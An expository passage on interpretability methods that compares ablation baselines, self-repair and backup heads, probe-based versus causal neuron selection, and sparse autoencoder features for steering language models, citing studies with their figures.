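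Agreement between setting units to zero and setting them to an average is informative only if the two values really differ. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), the effects of the two ablations correlate at 0.988 or higher in five models, but at only 0.54 in GPT-2. As the paper describes the procedure, the averaging ablation gave every unit the same number, an average over all units in all layers. In the five models that average was about 0.0001 or smaller, so the two ablations were practically the same edit.

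The choice of replacement value matters much more when researchers keep a small group of units and replace the rest. In Oskin's *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), replacing the parts that a prediction needed gave results within seven percentage points of each other, whether the replacements were zeros, averages or resampled values. When Oskin kept only those parts and replaced the rest, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with averages and 3% with resampled values. One likely reason is that values from another input promote another answer, whereas zeros add nothing.

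The six neurons for "an" passed their sufficiency test with the other MLP neurons set to zero. They might look less self-contained if the other neurons were instead given values from different text.

An ablation can also do damage just by making a large change at a sensitive point. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this in image classifiers. Replacing a block's output $x$ with its average $\bar{x}$ adds $\bar{x} - x$ to the residual stream. For comparison, they shuffled the entries of that vector and added the result, which has the same length but no longer matches what the block computed.

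In the smallest MambaVision model, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the effect of the shuffled change differed by only 0.016 points. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, the two edits differed by up to 8.75 points in a single layer, so the comparison can detect lost content when that content matters.

When Kousar and Zia removed all six attention blocks of the small MambaVision model together, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the losses from removing each block separately. Matched shuffled changes lowered it by only 7.8 points, so the blocks' content mattered a good deal, although tests of one block at a time had barely detected this.

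### The Hydra effect

Removing a component from a language model can similarly obscure its importance, because later components then change what they contribute. Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) gave one of the best-known early demonstrations, in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family.

They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one whose answer is Honus Wagner's sport, baseball. For each prompt, they measured every layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what a layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

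In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that use its output. In one example, when the team removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, also lowered it less.

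These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the lost logit. Removing a layer that directly added 2 to the logit would then lower it by only about 0.6. A researcher who looked only at that drop would greatly underestimate what the layer did in the intact model.

Earlier researchers had suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled it out as a necessary cause, because they had trained their model without it. They conjectured that training itself might occasionally break components, which would favor models that still work when this happens.

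### Removing the main circuit to find its backups

If backups matter only after the main components are gone, tests of the intact model may miss them. In July 2026, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, proposed measuring the effect of removing each component twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen main set $S$. The score of component $u$ is the difference:

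$$\text{score}(u) = E(u \text{ removed after } S) - E(u \text{ removed alone})$$

Here $E$ is how much removing $u$ changes the model's output. A component that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, and a backup scores high.

The experiment used GPT-2 small and sentences that mention two people and end just before the name of the one who receives something. Earlier work had identified three attention heads that write the correct name, along with eight backup heads. The intact model favored the correct name by a margin of 2.57.

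| Heads removed | Sum of the separate losses | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Neither group seems to matter much when removed alone, but removing both halves the margin. The new score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to about 40%, which is worse than chance, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage the removal does. The ranking also held up when the removed heads' outputs were replaced with averages or resampled values. However, only four of the eight highest-scoring heads were known backups.

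To check that the backups' response supports the answer, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads and held the eight known backups at their original outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57. It fell by 0.90 when they instead held the eight heads that their method ranked highest. But this test isn't specific to backups, because holding eight heads chosen by another method lowered the margin by 1.36, and none of those were known backups.

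Evidence beyond this example is weaker. Across 12 further combinations of prompts and main heads, the rank correlation between the scores and measured repair was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12.

The backups also account for only about half of the compensation. The three main heads directly added 2.52 to the right name's margin. Removing them raised the backups' contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11. The other 133 heads together had lowered the margin by 0.77 in the intact model, but after the removal they raised it by 0.39, a gain of 1.16.

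### Was the opposition there all along?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (October 2026) argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair doesn't require a component that switches on in response to damage. A fixed relationship between components can produce the same measurements.

Suppose a main head contributes $c = 2$ to the margin, and a second head contributes $1.5 - 0.5c$:

| Removed | Main head | Second head | Margin | Loss |
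|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | – |
| Main head | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Second head | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

The second head follows the same formula whether or not the main head is present. Removing the main head still triples the second head's contribution, and removing both causes a larger loss than the two separate losses combined, so the result looks just like self-repair.

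Partial removal can help tell the two accounts apart. If the main head is at half strength, the formula gives the second head a contribution of 1.0, whereas a head that switches on only after serious damage would still contribute 0.5.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true and false statements in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single fact. In every model, one or two MLP neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The team moved these core neurons gradually from their value on one statement to their value on its partner, and measured how much other units contributed to the verdict. They described the position by a dose $\lambda$, where $+1$ means the original value, 0 the midpoint and $-1$ a complete swap. A unit's contribution was approximately

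$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

with constants $b$ and $\gamma$ for each unit (strictly, $b$ can differ between true and false statements). A negative $\gamma$ means that the unit contributes more to the right verdict as the core weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call such a unit a counterweight. Of the 81 units they tested, 52 were counterweights, 16 moved in the same direction as the core, and 13 showed no reliable relationship. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two doses in between fairly well, although other smooth curves might have done so too.

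The same scale shows how far an ordinary ablation moves a neuron. If the neuron's value is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, setting it to $v$ gives the dose

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A neuron might have a value of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. On the true statement, setting it to the midpoint, 4, gives a dose of 0, and swapping in the partner's value, 3, gives −1. Setting it to zero gives −4, far more than a complete swap. On the false statement, setting it to zero gives +4, which exaggerates the signal for "false" instead of removing it. Zeroing this neuron would therefore push the model toward "false" in both cases.

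Averages can also miss the midpoint. For the two main heads the team studied in GPT-2 small, the average fell outside the range between the paired values in 8% of pairs for one head and 40% for the other. An average outside one pair's narrow range may still be an ordinary value for a neuron. But on the capital-city questions in Yavuz's experiment, zero was about 20 typical deviations from the 12 neurons' normal values.

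### What remains of the backups

The dose account fits the Hydra effect's late MLP layers well. They already lowered the preferred answer's score, and they lowered it less when a layer that raised it was removed. The account also explains why much of the compensation in GPT-2 small came from heads that had been lowering the right name's score. The 70% figure still holds, but at least part of the "repair" is weaker suppression of the answer.

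The known backups also behave more like the second head in the formula than like replacements that switch on only when the main heads fail. Gong and colleagues gradually removed the main heads and measured how much the margin depended on a backup. The average loss rose almost linearly, from 0.047 with no removal to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 at 25, 50, 75 and 100% removal. An average over eight heads could hide some that switch on at different points, but there is no sign that they all switch on at the same point.

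But a head can be both a counterweight and a backup. In the invented example, the second head still supplies a margin of 1.5 after the main head is removed. In GPT-2 small, the margin for the right name is still 2.29 without the three main heads. A steering edit that suppresses those heads will therefore leave the behaviour largely intact, whether the other heads switched on or were following a fixed formula.

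The claim that one mechanism explains self-repair in general also goes beyond the evidence, which comes from true-or-false verdicts and one task in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues found a reliable negative slope in five of the seven heads that they list as backups and could test, while the other two barely responded. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that contributes nothing in the intact model and switches on only after an ablation.

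### Two mistakes when choosing what to steer

One mistake is to read a weak effect as proof that a unit doesn't matter. Anyone who ranked groups of heads in GPT-2 small by the damage their removal causes might pass over the three main heads, whose loss costs only 0.28, even though they directly supply 2.52. Several controls guard against this:

- Check that the replacement really changed the unit. A value from an input with the same answer may leave it almost as it was.
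- Compare the unit's direct effect with its total effect. If the direct effect is much larger, something is probably compensating.
- Remove the unit and hold later components at their original values, to see how much of the output their response was preserving.
- Remove likely substitutes together with the unit. A joint loss well above the sum of the separate losses suggests that they cover for one another.

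The opposite mistake is to read a strong effect as proof that a unit holds the concept. Someone might label Yavuz's 12 neurons "capital cities" and try to steer the model from Paris to Stockholm by giving them their values from a question about Sweden. The experiment suggests that nothing would happen. Setting them to zero would change the output, but it would weaken the model's answers about every capital in the test. The controls here are different:

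- Remove random neurons from the same layers. This shows that the choice of neurons matters, though Yavuz's group passed this test easily.
- Insert values from inputs that have the same format but different content. If the output barely changes, the unit's content probably isn't what matters.
- Make a shuffled change of the same size at the same point, to see how much damage any disturbance would do there.
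- Try several strengths within the unit's usual range. An effect that appears only at an extreme value says little about what the unit normally does.
- Insert values from an input with a known rival answer, and check that the model moves toward that answer in particular. Values from unrelated inputs should not have the same effect.

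## Does a neuron that reveals a concept also control it?

Large models have hundreds of thousands of neurons, so researchers often need a quick way to choose a few to intervene on. Many use a probe, as in the earlier work on sycophancy and hallucination neurons. Because a probe uses only recorded activations, it can show that a neuron's value correlates with a concept, but not that changing the neuron would change the output.

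### Choosing neurons with a probe

Given texts labelled for a concept, a linear probe learns a weight for each of the activations $h_1, \dots, h_d$:

$$P(\text{concept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 h_1 + \dots + w_d h_d + b)}}$$

Researchers then rank the neurons by absolute weight, $|w_i|$, and keep the top $k$. The ranking makes sense only if the neurons' activations have similar scales, because a neuron with activations ten times smaller needs a weight ten times larger to have the same influence.

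Correlated neurons make the ranking arbitrary, as may have happened with the hallucination neurons. Suppose two neurons both have value 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and the probe needs a total of 4 to be confident:

| Weights | Total when the concept is present | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| (0, 4) | 4 | 4 | 16 |
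| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 8 |

All three probes make the same predictions. A penalty on absolute weights is the same for all three, so a tiny difference in scale may determine which neuron ranks first. A penalty on squared weights is smallest for (2, 2), which puts both neurons on the list. If a concept had three parts, each carried by such a pair, there would be $2^3 = 8$ equally good lists of three neurons, and two of those lists could have no neuron in common.

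The labels also contain no information about how the neurons affect the model's output. If later layers use only neuron 1, a probe that relies on neuron 2 will still predict the concept perfectly, but changing neuron 2 will have no effect on the output.

A probe can even give a large weight to a neuron that doesn't carry the concept. Suppose neuron 1 equals the concept's strength plus an unrelated fluctuation, and neuron 2 equals the fluctuation alone. The best probe subtracts neuron 2 from neuron 1, so it gives them equally large weights. Neuron 2 helps the probe by cancelling the fluctuation, but steering it would be a mistake unless the model does the same subtraction.

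### How many neurons does a concept need?

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to count the neurons that reveal a concept, in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* They studied translation and language models built on LSTMs, a design older than the transformer, and defined a neuron as one entry of the hidden state. They trained probes for grammatical and semantic categories with both L1 and L2 penalties. For each category, they counted how many of the highest-weighted neurons made up a quarter of the total weight. Months of the year needed a couple of neurons and the end of a sentence fewer than ten, while nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen each.

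Those counts depend on the penalties and on the choice of a quarter. A retraining experiment shows more clearly how widely the model spread the information. The team kept only the top or bottom tenth of the ranking and tested how well a probe could identify parts of speech in English:

| Neurons kept | Original probe, other neurons zeroed | Probe retrained on these neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
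| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

The probe reached 93.5% with all the neurons. The bottom tenth looked useless until the team retrained the probe. A neuron can therefore have a low weight because other neurons make it redundant, rather than because it lacks information.

But a rule that gives every word its most frequent tag scores 91.6% on the same test without using any neurons. The probe may have done little more than recognise words and memorise their tags. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), which applied the same ranking method to newer models, also raises this concern.

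Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, test for memorisation. Researchers give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The model never learned these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 94% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels has a selectivity of only 4 points, so its accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence that the model represents them.

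Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, used selectivity to compare two probes on M-BERT, a multilingual model whose vectors have 768 coordinates. They tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. One probe was linear. The other, a Gaussian probe, assumed that each coordinate's activations form a bell curve. The Gaussian probe was usually more accurate but less selective. In roughly half the combinations, one probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own ranking. A probe's accuracy on its top $k$ neurons is therefore a poor measure of how good its ranking is.

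A probe limited to very few neurons is less able to memorise. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used such probes on MLP neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They probed for over 100 concepts, lowering the maximum number of neurons from 256 to 1. A single neuron was often enough to recognise that a passage was in French or that code was in the language Go. Recognising the phrase "social security" took more than one neuron. Three neurons responded to it and to many unrelated phrases, but their sum separated it almost perfectly from everything else the team observed.

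A concept isn't always distributed just because a probe needs several neurons to detect it. Gurnee and colleagues note that a probe for living female soccer players might need three neurons because the model has separate ones for being alive, being female and playing soccer. A larger model might also replace a single neuron for capital letters with separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the sparsest probe can miss important neurons that duplicate the ones it uses.

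### Encoded information and used information

A control task tests the probe rather than the model. A model can encode a concept without using it, or without depending on the particular neuron that reveals it. Gurnee and colleagues zeroed neurons that identified the kind of text. In the smallest Pythia model, which has about 12,000 MLP neurons, zeroing a French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8%. In the largest, which has about 524,000, the increase was 0.2%. We therefore learn very little about how much a model relies on a French neuron just by finding one.

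Antverg and Belinkov tested for use by editing M-BERT's coordinates. To change a word from present to past tense, for example, they added

$$\alpha_i\,(q_i^{\text{past}} - q_i^{\text{present}})$$

to each chosen coordinate $i$, where $q_i$ is the coordinate's average on words of that tense, and $\alpha_i$ fell from 8 for the top-ranked coordinate to 0 for the lowest-ranked. An edit succeeded if the model's prediction changed only in the intended attribute. Turning "makes" into "made" counted, but turning it into "prepared" didn't.

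They tried the rankings from both probes and a third ranking that uses no probe, only the difference between the two averages at each coordinate. The table gives the success rate in layer 2 at the point where editing more coordinates stopped helping, with the number of coordinates edited in brackets.

| Attribute | Linear probe | Gaussian probe | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
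| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |

The Gaussian ranking gave the best short lists of neurons for reading an attribute, but it was generally the worst for changing one. The difference of averages was usually the worst of the three for reading, but in most cases the best for changing an attribute. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses, but is not the same.

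However, the third ranking may have done better partly because its edits were larger. The edit moves each coordinate in proportion to the difference between its averages, and this ranking picks the coordinates with the largest differences, so it produces the largest edit for a given number of coordinates. Comparing the rankings at equal edit size would show how much this affected the results.

Even the best lists had side effects. When Antverg and Belinkov edited 50 coordinates for Spanish gender, the model got 49% of words wrong. Only 37% of words changed in the intended way, so about a quarter of the errors were unintended. When the same number of coordinates were zeroed, the model got 1% of words wrong, none in the intended way. In most cases, about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2 could be zeroed without affecting the output, so an ablation that has no effect here is weak evidence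 about which coordinates encode gender.

Haider and colleagues, who proposed editing ranges of activation, also compared ways of choosing coordinates. They zeroed 30% of the coordinates to make a model fail on one emotion, and recorded how many percentage points of accuracy it lost on that emotion and on the others:

| Model | Coordinates ranked by | Target emotion | Other emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
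| GPT-2 | Average absolute activation | 73.5 | 10.3 |
| GPT-2 | Difference of averages | 52.4 | 8.6 |
| GPT-2 | Probe weights | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| Llama | Average absolute activation | 80.5 | 51.1 |
| Llama | Difference of averages | 75.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama | Probe weights | 17.7 | 16.9 |

Every method also damaged the other emotions. In Llama, zeroing the probe's choices harmed the other emotions nearly as much as the target. Haider and colleagues suggest polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one concept, as one explanation. The size of the edit probably matters too. A probe can give a large weight to a coordinate whose values are small, and zeroing a small value changes little, whereas ranking by absolute activation picks the coordinates that zeroing changes most.

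### Detecting a word or producing it

A unit can respond to one concept and affect a different one in the model's output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured both the input and the effect of SAE features in two Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they multiplied its decoder direction by the matrix that produces the model's final token scores, after a rescaling step. This gave the 20 tokens that the feature would promote most if it acted on the output directly.

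The input score is the share of the feature's strongest trigger tokens that also appear on its list. For the output score, they turned the feature up strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and computed

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where $p$ is the probability of the listed token that the model then ranks highest, $r$ is that token's rank, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The score is the increase in this quantity caused by the edit.

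One feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues turned it up, the model eventually kept repeating "school". This makes sense if the feature signals that the current word is "primary", because "school" often comes next. A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At moderate strength, it made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess. Even with an input score of 0, the feature could be detecting contexts where hair is about to come up instead of the word itself.

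In a sample of 100 features per layer, those in the first half of the model mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. Those in the last third showed the reverse pattern, and those in between tended to score low on both. The common practice of choosing features by the texts that activate them can therefore select many that are useless for steering.

When Arad and colleagues kept only features with output scores of at least 0.9, the average number of listed tokens in a short steered text rose from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Random selections of the same size brought no significant gain. This result is partly built in, because the output score and the test both look for the same 20 tokens. AxBench, a benchmark in which another language model grades steered texts, is more independent:

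| Method on Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench's creators reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain from filtering, but they are comparing their filtered features with earlier published scores. Relative to their own rerun, filtering raised the score by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. Filtering also removes the concepts whose features fail the test, while the competing methods' scores cover every concept. The output score is therefore good at predicting which features will steer well, but it doesn't help with a concept whose feature has a low score.

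*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering it. Features with directions close to a probe's tend to steer about equally well.

### Tests that read and edit the same units

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) audited seven ways of ranking a model's units. Their units were rows of weight matrices, each of which produces one entry of a vector inside the model. They zeroed the 30% of rows that each method ranked least important in Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity rose to about 140,000 when they ranked rows by average activation, but was only 98 with integrated gradients, which estimates each row's effect on the output. Reproducibility is poor evidence that a ranking identifies the right units, because the activation ranking was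 the more reproducible of the two. Its rank correlation between samples of 8 and 128 texts was 0.994, compared with 0.965 for integrated gradients.

The team then tried to make the model refuse more harmful requests. They looked for rows that promoted openings such as "Sure" over refusals, and that did this more on harmful prompts than on matched harmless ones. Zeroing these rows raised refusal of hateful and criminal requests from 49% or less to between 82% and 95%, while the model refused at most 8% of the harmless prompts. Zeroing rows with high average activation lowered refusal of hateful requests from 49% to 12%. As another control, the team zeroed the same number of rows in each layer but chose them at random. The model refused 27% of hateful requests, compared with 81% in the same run when the team zeroed the rows it had selected.

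The edit also had large side effects. Refusals of harmless questions that look harmful rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 22 to 34 points. The audit shows that activity is a bad guide to control, but it leaves open how well a good probe would have done. It didn't test the closest equivalent, which would rank rows by how much their activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts.

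Ranking units by their estimated effect doesn't produce a unique list either. Two such methods both increased refusal, although only about 6 to 11 of every 100 rows in one method's top 1% were also in the other's. Their Jaccard overlap, the number of rows on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was 3 to 6%. Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, and they do not claim that any one set is necessary.

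Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) compare reading and control most directly, in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70m and compared pairs of sentence openings such as "The dog that the cat sees" and "The dogs that the cat sees". To test whether a feature reveals number, they measured how far its values overlapped between singular and plural sentences. To test whether it controls number, they replaced its value with the one from the partner sentence and measured the model's preference between singular and plural forms of 367 verbs. The effect is the fraction of the original gap in preference between the two sentences that the replacement closes.

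A feature that reveals a concept sometimes also controls it. One feature in the first MLP block marks plural nouns, and lowering it on the subject made the model favor singular verbs. But more features mark plural nouns than affect the model's choice of verb form, so some reveal grammatical number without controlling agreement.

A feature can also affect the output without tracking the relevant concept. Turning up one feature in the fifth MLP block strongly promoted plural verbs, but in ordinary runs its value followed the noun inside the clause ("cat") and not the main subject ("dogs"), so the model wasn't using it to make the verb agree with the main subject. Such a feature may still work well for steering, but its effect isn't evidence of how the model normally chooses the verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore recommend also checking that a feature takes clearly different values in the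 contexts where the model is supposed to use it.

Control can also depend on the direction of the edit. The table shows the effect of the strongest plural feature in each model's embedding layer on sentences like these:

| Model | Removing it from a plural noun | Adding it to a singular noun |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.69 |

Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest that the models treat singular as the default and mark only the plural, although the Llama figures don't show the same asymmetry in control. A probe gives each feature a single weight, so it can't show that a feature suppresses a concept better than it promotes it.

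We also can't count the features that pass both tests as separate carriers of the concept. Removing any one of eight plural features in Pythia-70m's embedding layer had a substantial effect, but the eight effects add up to 3.6 times the whole gap between singular and plural sentences, so they can't be independent shares of it. One possible reason is that the features' directions overlap, so removing one also removes part of the others.

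## Do sparse autoencoders give one unit per concept?

SAE researchers hoped that features and concepts would match one to one, but one layer of a small model had eight plural features. Trained SAEs come closer to a one-to-one match than residual-stream coordinates do, but some features still serve several concepts, and many concepts still involve several features. A larger dictionary reduces the sharing of features between concepts but tends to split broad concepts among more features.

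### Features share less than coordinates do

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared SAE features with residual-stream coordinates in Gemma 2 2B. They used five labelled text datasets, including words sorted by part of speech and encyclopedia entries sorted into 14 categories. For each class, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation. They then measured overlap by dividing the number of units that appeared on every list by the number that appeared on at least one. For the four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% for coordinates and 18% for an SAE with 16,000 features. An SAE with 65,000 features had less overlap than the smaller one on all five datasets.

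A unit can appear on every list and still take clearly different values for different classes. The team therefore also measured how far apart those values are. If $f_i$ is the distribution of a unit's activations on texts of class $i$, and there are $k$ classes, the unit's separability score is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H\big(\tfrac{1}{k}\sum_i f_i\big) - \tfrac{1}{k}\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure in bits of how spread out a distribution is. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose a unit is either on or off, and is on for 80% of sports stories and 20% of business stories. Over both classes together it is on half the time, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Within each class the entropy is 0.72 bits. The difference is 0.28, and its square root gives a score of 0.53.

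| Dataset | Classes | Coordinates | SAE, 16,000 features | SAE, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 4 | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| AG-News | 4 | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 6 | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Named entities | 7 | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |
| DBPedia-14 | 14 | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |

The numerator inside the square root is the information that a unit's value gives about the class, if all classes are equally common. Identifying one of 14 encyclopedia categories takes $\log_2 14 \approx 3.8$ bits. A coordinate with the average score of 0.405 gives 0.6 bits, and a feature with a score of 0.680 gives 1.8. The feature is much more informative, but it still gives less than half the information needed to identify a category by itself.

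The scoring rule also favours SAEs. Fereidouni and colleagues give a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all come from one class. A feature that was active only twice, both times on entries about companies, would score 1. Residual-stream coordinates are almost never exactly zero, so they can't benefit from this rule. Some of the SAEs' advantage may therefore come from rarely active features, and larger dictionaries probably contain more of those.

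### Editing by what a feature distinguishes

If features separate classes better than coordinates do, edits to features should be more precise. Fereidouni and colleagues checked this with the same kind of test as Haider and colleagues, in which an edit should make the model fail on one class only. Their method, posterior-based suppression, shrinks a unit's activation $x$ according to the probability that a text with this value belongs to the target class $t$:

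$$x' = (1 - \pi)\,x, \qquad \pi = \frac{f_t(x)}{f_1(x) + \dots + f_k(x)}$$

Suppose a feature has the value 10, and this value is three times as common on sports stories as on business stories and never occurs on other news. An edit targeting sports then has $\pi = 0.75$ and shrinks the value to 2.5, while an edit targeting business has $\pi = 0.25$ and shrinks it only to 7.5. Either edit leaves values more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target class's average unchanged.

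The team scored each edit by how much more accuracy fell on the target class than on the other classes, and did the same for the model's confidence. Four SAEs and five datasets gave 40 comparisons between features and coordinates. With posterior-based suppression, features scored higher in 38 of them. Both exceptions involved parts of speech and the same 16,000-feature SAE. With full masking, which sets the most active units to zero, features scored higher in only 19.

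Separating accuracy from confidence, and including the other three edits the team tried, shows where features help:

| Edit | Features better on accuracy | Features better on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AURA | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Posterior-based suppression | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Adaptive dampening | 17 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Range masking | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Full masking | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

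AURA, an earlier method, shrinks each unit by a fixed factor that depends on how well the unit distinguishes the target class from the rest. It ignores the unit's current value, yet features did better in every comparison. Range masking and adaptive dampening use the current value, but only to check whether it is typical of the target class. The benefit of an SAE therefore seems to depend mainly on whether the edit takes the other classes into account. Someone who zeroes the features most active on a topic will benefit much less from the SAE than someone who favours features that are active on that topic and mostly inactive on others.

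Posterior-based suppression raised perplexity by less than 1 in every test on Gemma, while full masking raised it by 1.7 to 23.6. But the posterior-based method protects only the classes the researcher has listed. If a feature is also used for legal language, and none of the labelled texts contain any, the formula does not protect that use.

### Splitting, absorption and families

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how concepts and features can fail to match by treating both as sets of inputs. A concept is the set of inputs that people would label with it, and a feature is the set of inputs that activate it. A perfect match requires the two sets to be the same.

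Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones that are rarely active together. For example, given texts about football, tennis, chess and opera, a dictionary with two features might use one for football and tennis and the other for chess and opera. With four features, each subject can have its own. Chess and opera then no longer share a feature, but sport is split across two. A researcher who wants to suppress sport and finds only the football feature will leave tennis untouched. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* therefore suggests including split features alongside the top-ranked ones when choosing features.

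Feature absorption occurs when a general feature stays inactive on some of its own examples because a more specific feature covers them. Training encourages this because the sparsity penalty increases with total feature strength. Suppose the vector for a token that begins with "st" has a strength of 1 along a direction for "begins with s" and 1 along a perpendicular direction for "st". Two separate features would have a total strength of 2, but a single feature pointing halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same vector with a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

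Zhang and colleagues found a case like this in an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B. This SAE has no sparsity penalty but keeps only the 40 highest-scoring features on each token, so using one feature to represent two things leaves room for another feature. Its feature for the letter "s" was inactive on 682 tokens that begin with "s". On 306 of those, a feature for the fragment "st" was active instead. Zeroing the "s" feature would do nothing on any of the 682 tokens, even if the model still encodes their first letter.

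The "st" feature also responds to "estanding", which doesn't begin with "s", so it doesn't fit the usual description of absorption as a specific concept taking over part of a general one. For almost every absorbing feature in the SAEs that Zhang and colleagues examined, about half of the tokens it responded to didn't begin with the letter in question. They conclude that absorption can be an overlap between two of the model's own concepts, neither of which matches the concept people had in mind.

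A feature family is a group of features that tend to be active together. In the Gemma SAEs, one feature responds to forms of the word "add" and another to verbs connected with sorting. The tokens that activate both are mostly "add", "insert" and "delete". Together the two features represent editing a list quite precisely, though neither does alone. Turning up only one of them would probably also bring in the parts of its meaning that are unrelated to editing a list.

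### Why some concepts need several features

Zhang and colleagues' geometry explains why a family may be unavoidable. In an SAE that uses a ReLU, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose the inputs lie on a temperature scale, with cold from 0 to 10 degrees, lukewarm from 20 to 30 and hot from 40 to 50. No single boundary can isolate lukewarm. Two features can do it together:

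$$f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(t - 15), \qquad f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(35 - t)$$

The feature $f_1$ is active on lukewarm and hot, and $f_2$ is active on cold and lukewarm. Each looks polysemantic, but lukewarm is the only one of the three concepts that activates both, so together they identify it exactly. Raising $f_1$ to make something seem lukewarm would also make it seem hotter.

The concept "extreme temperature" is harder still to represent because it includes both cold and hot but not the lukewarm range between them. Any set of ReLU features that are all active on every extreme temperature would also all be active on lukewarm. The dictionary could only cover the concept with separate features for cold and hot, as in feature splitting.

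Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on an artificial dataset of clusters of points in a plane. They measured how well features matched a concept with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls when the features miss some of the concept's inputs or include others. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single ReLU feature scored 0.405, and seven features together scored 0.887.

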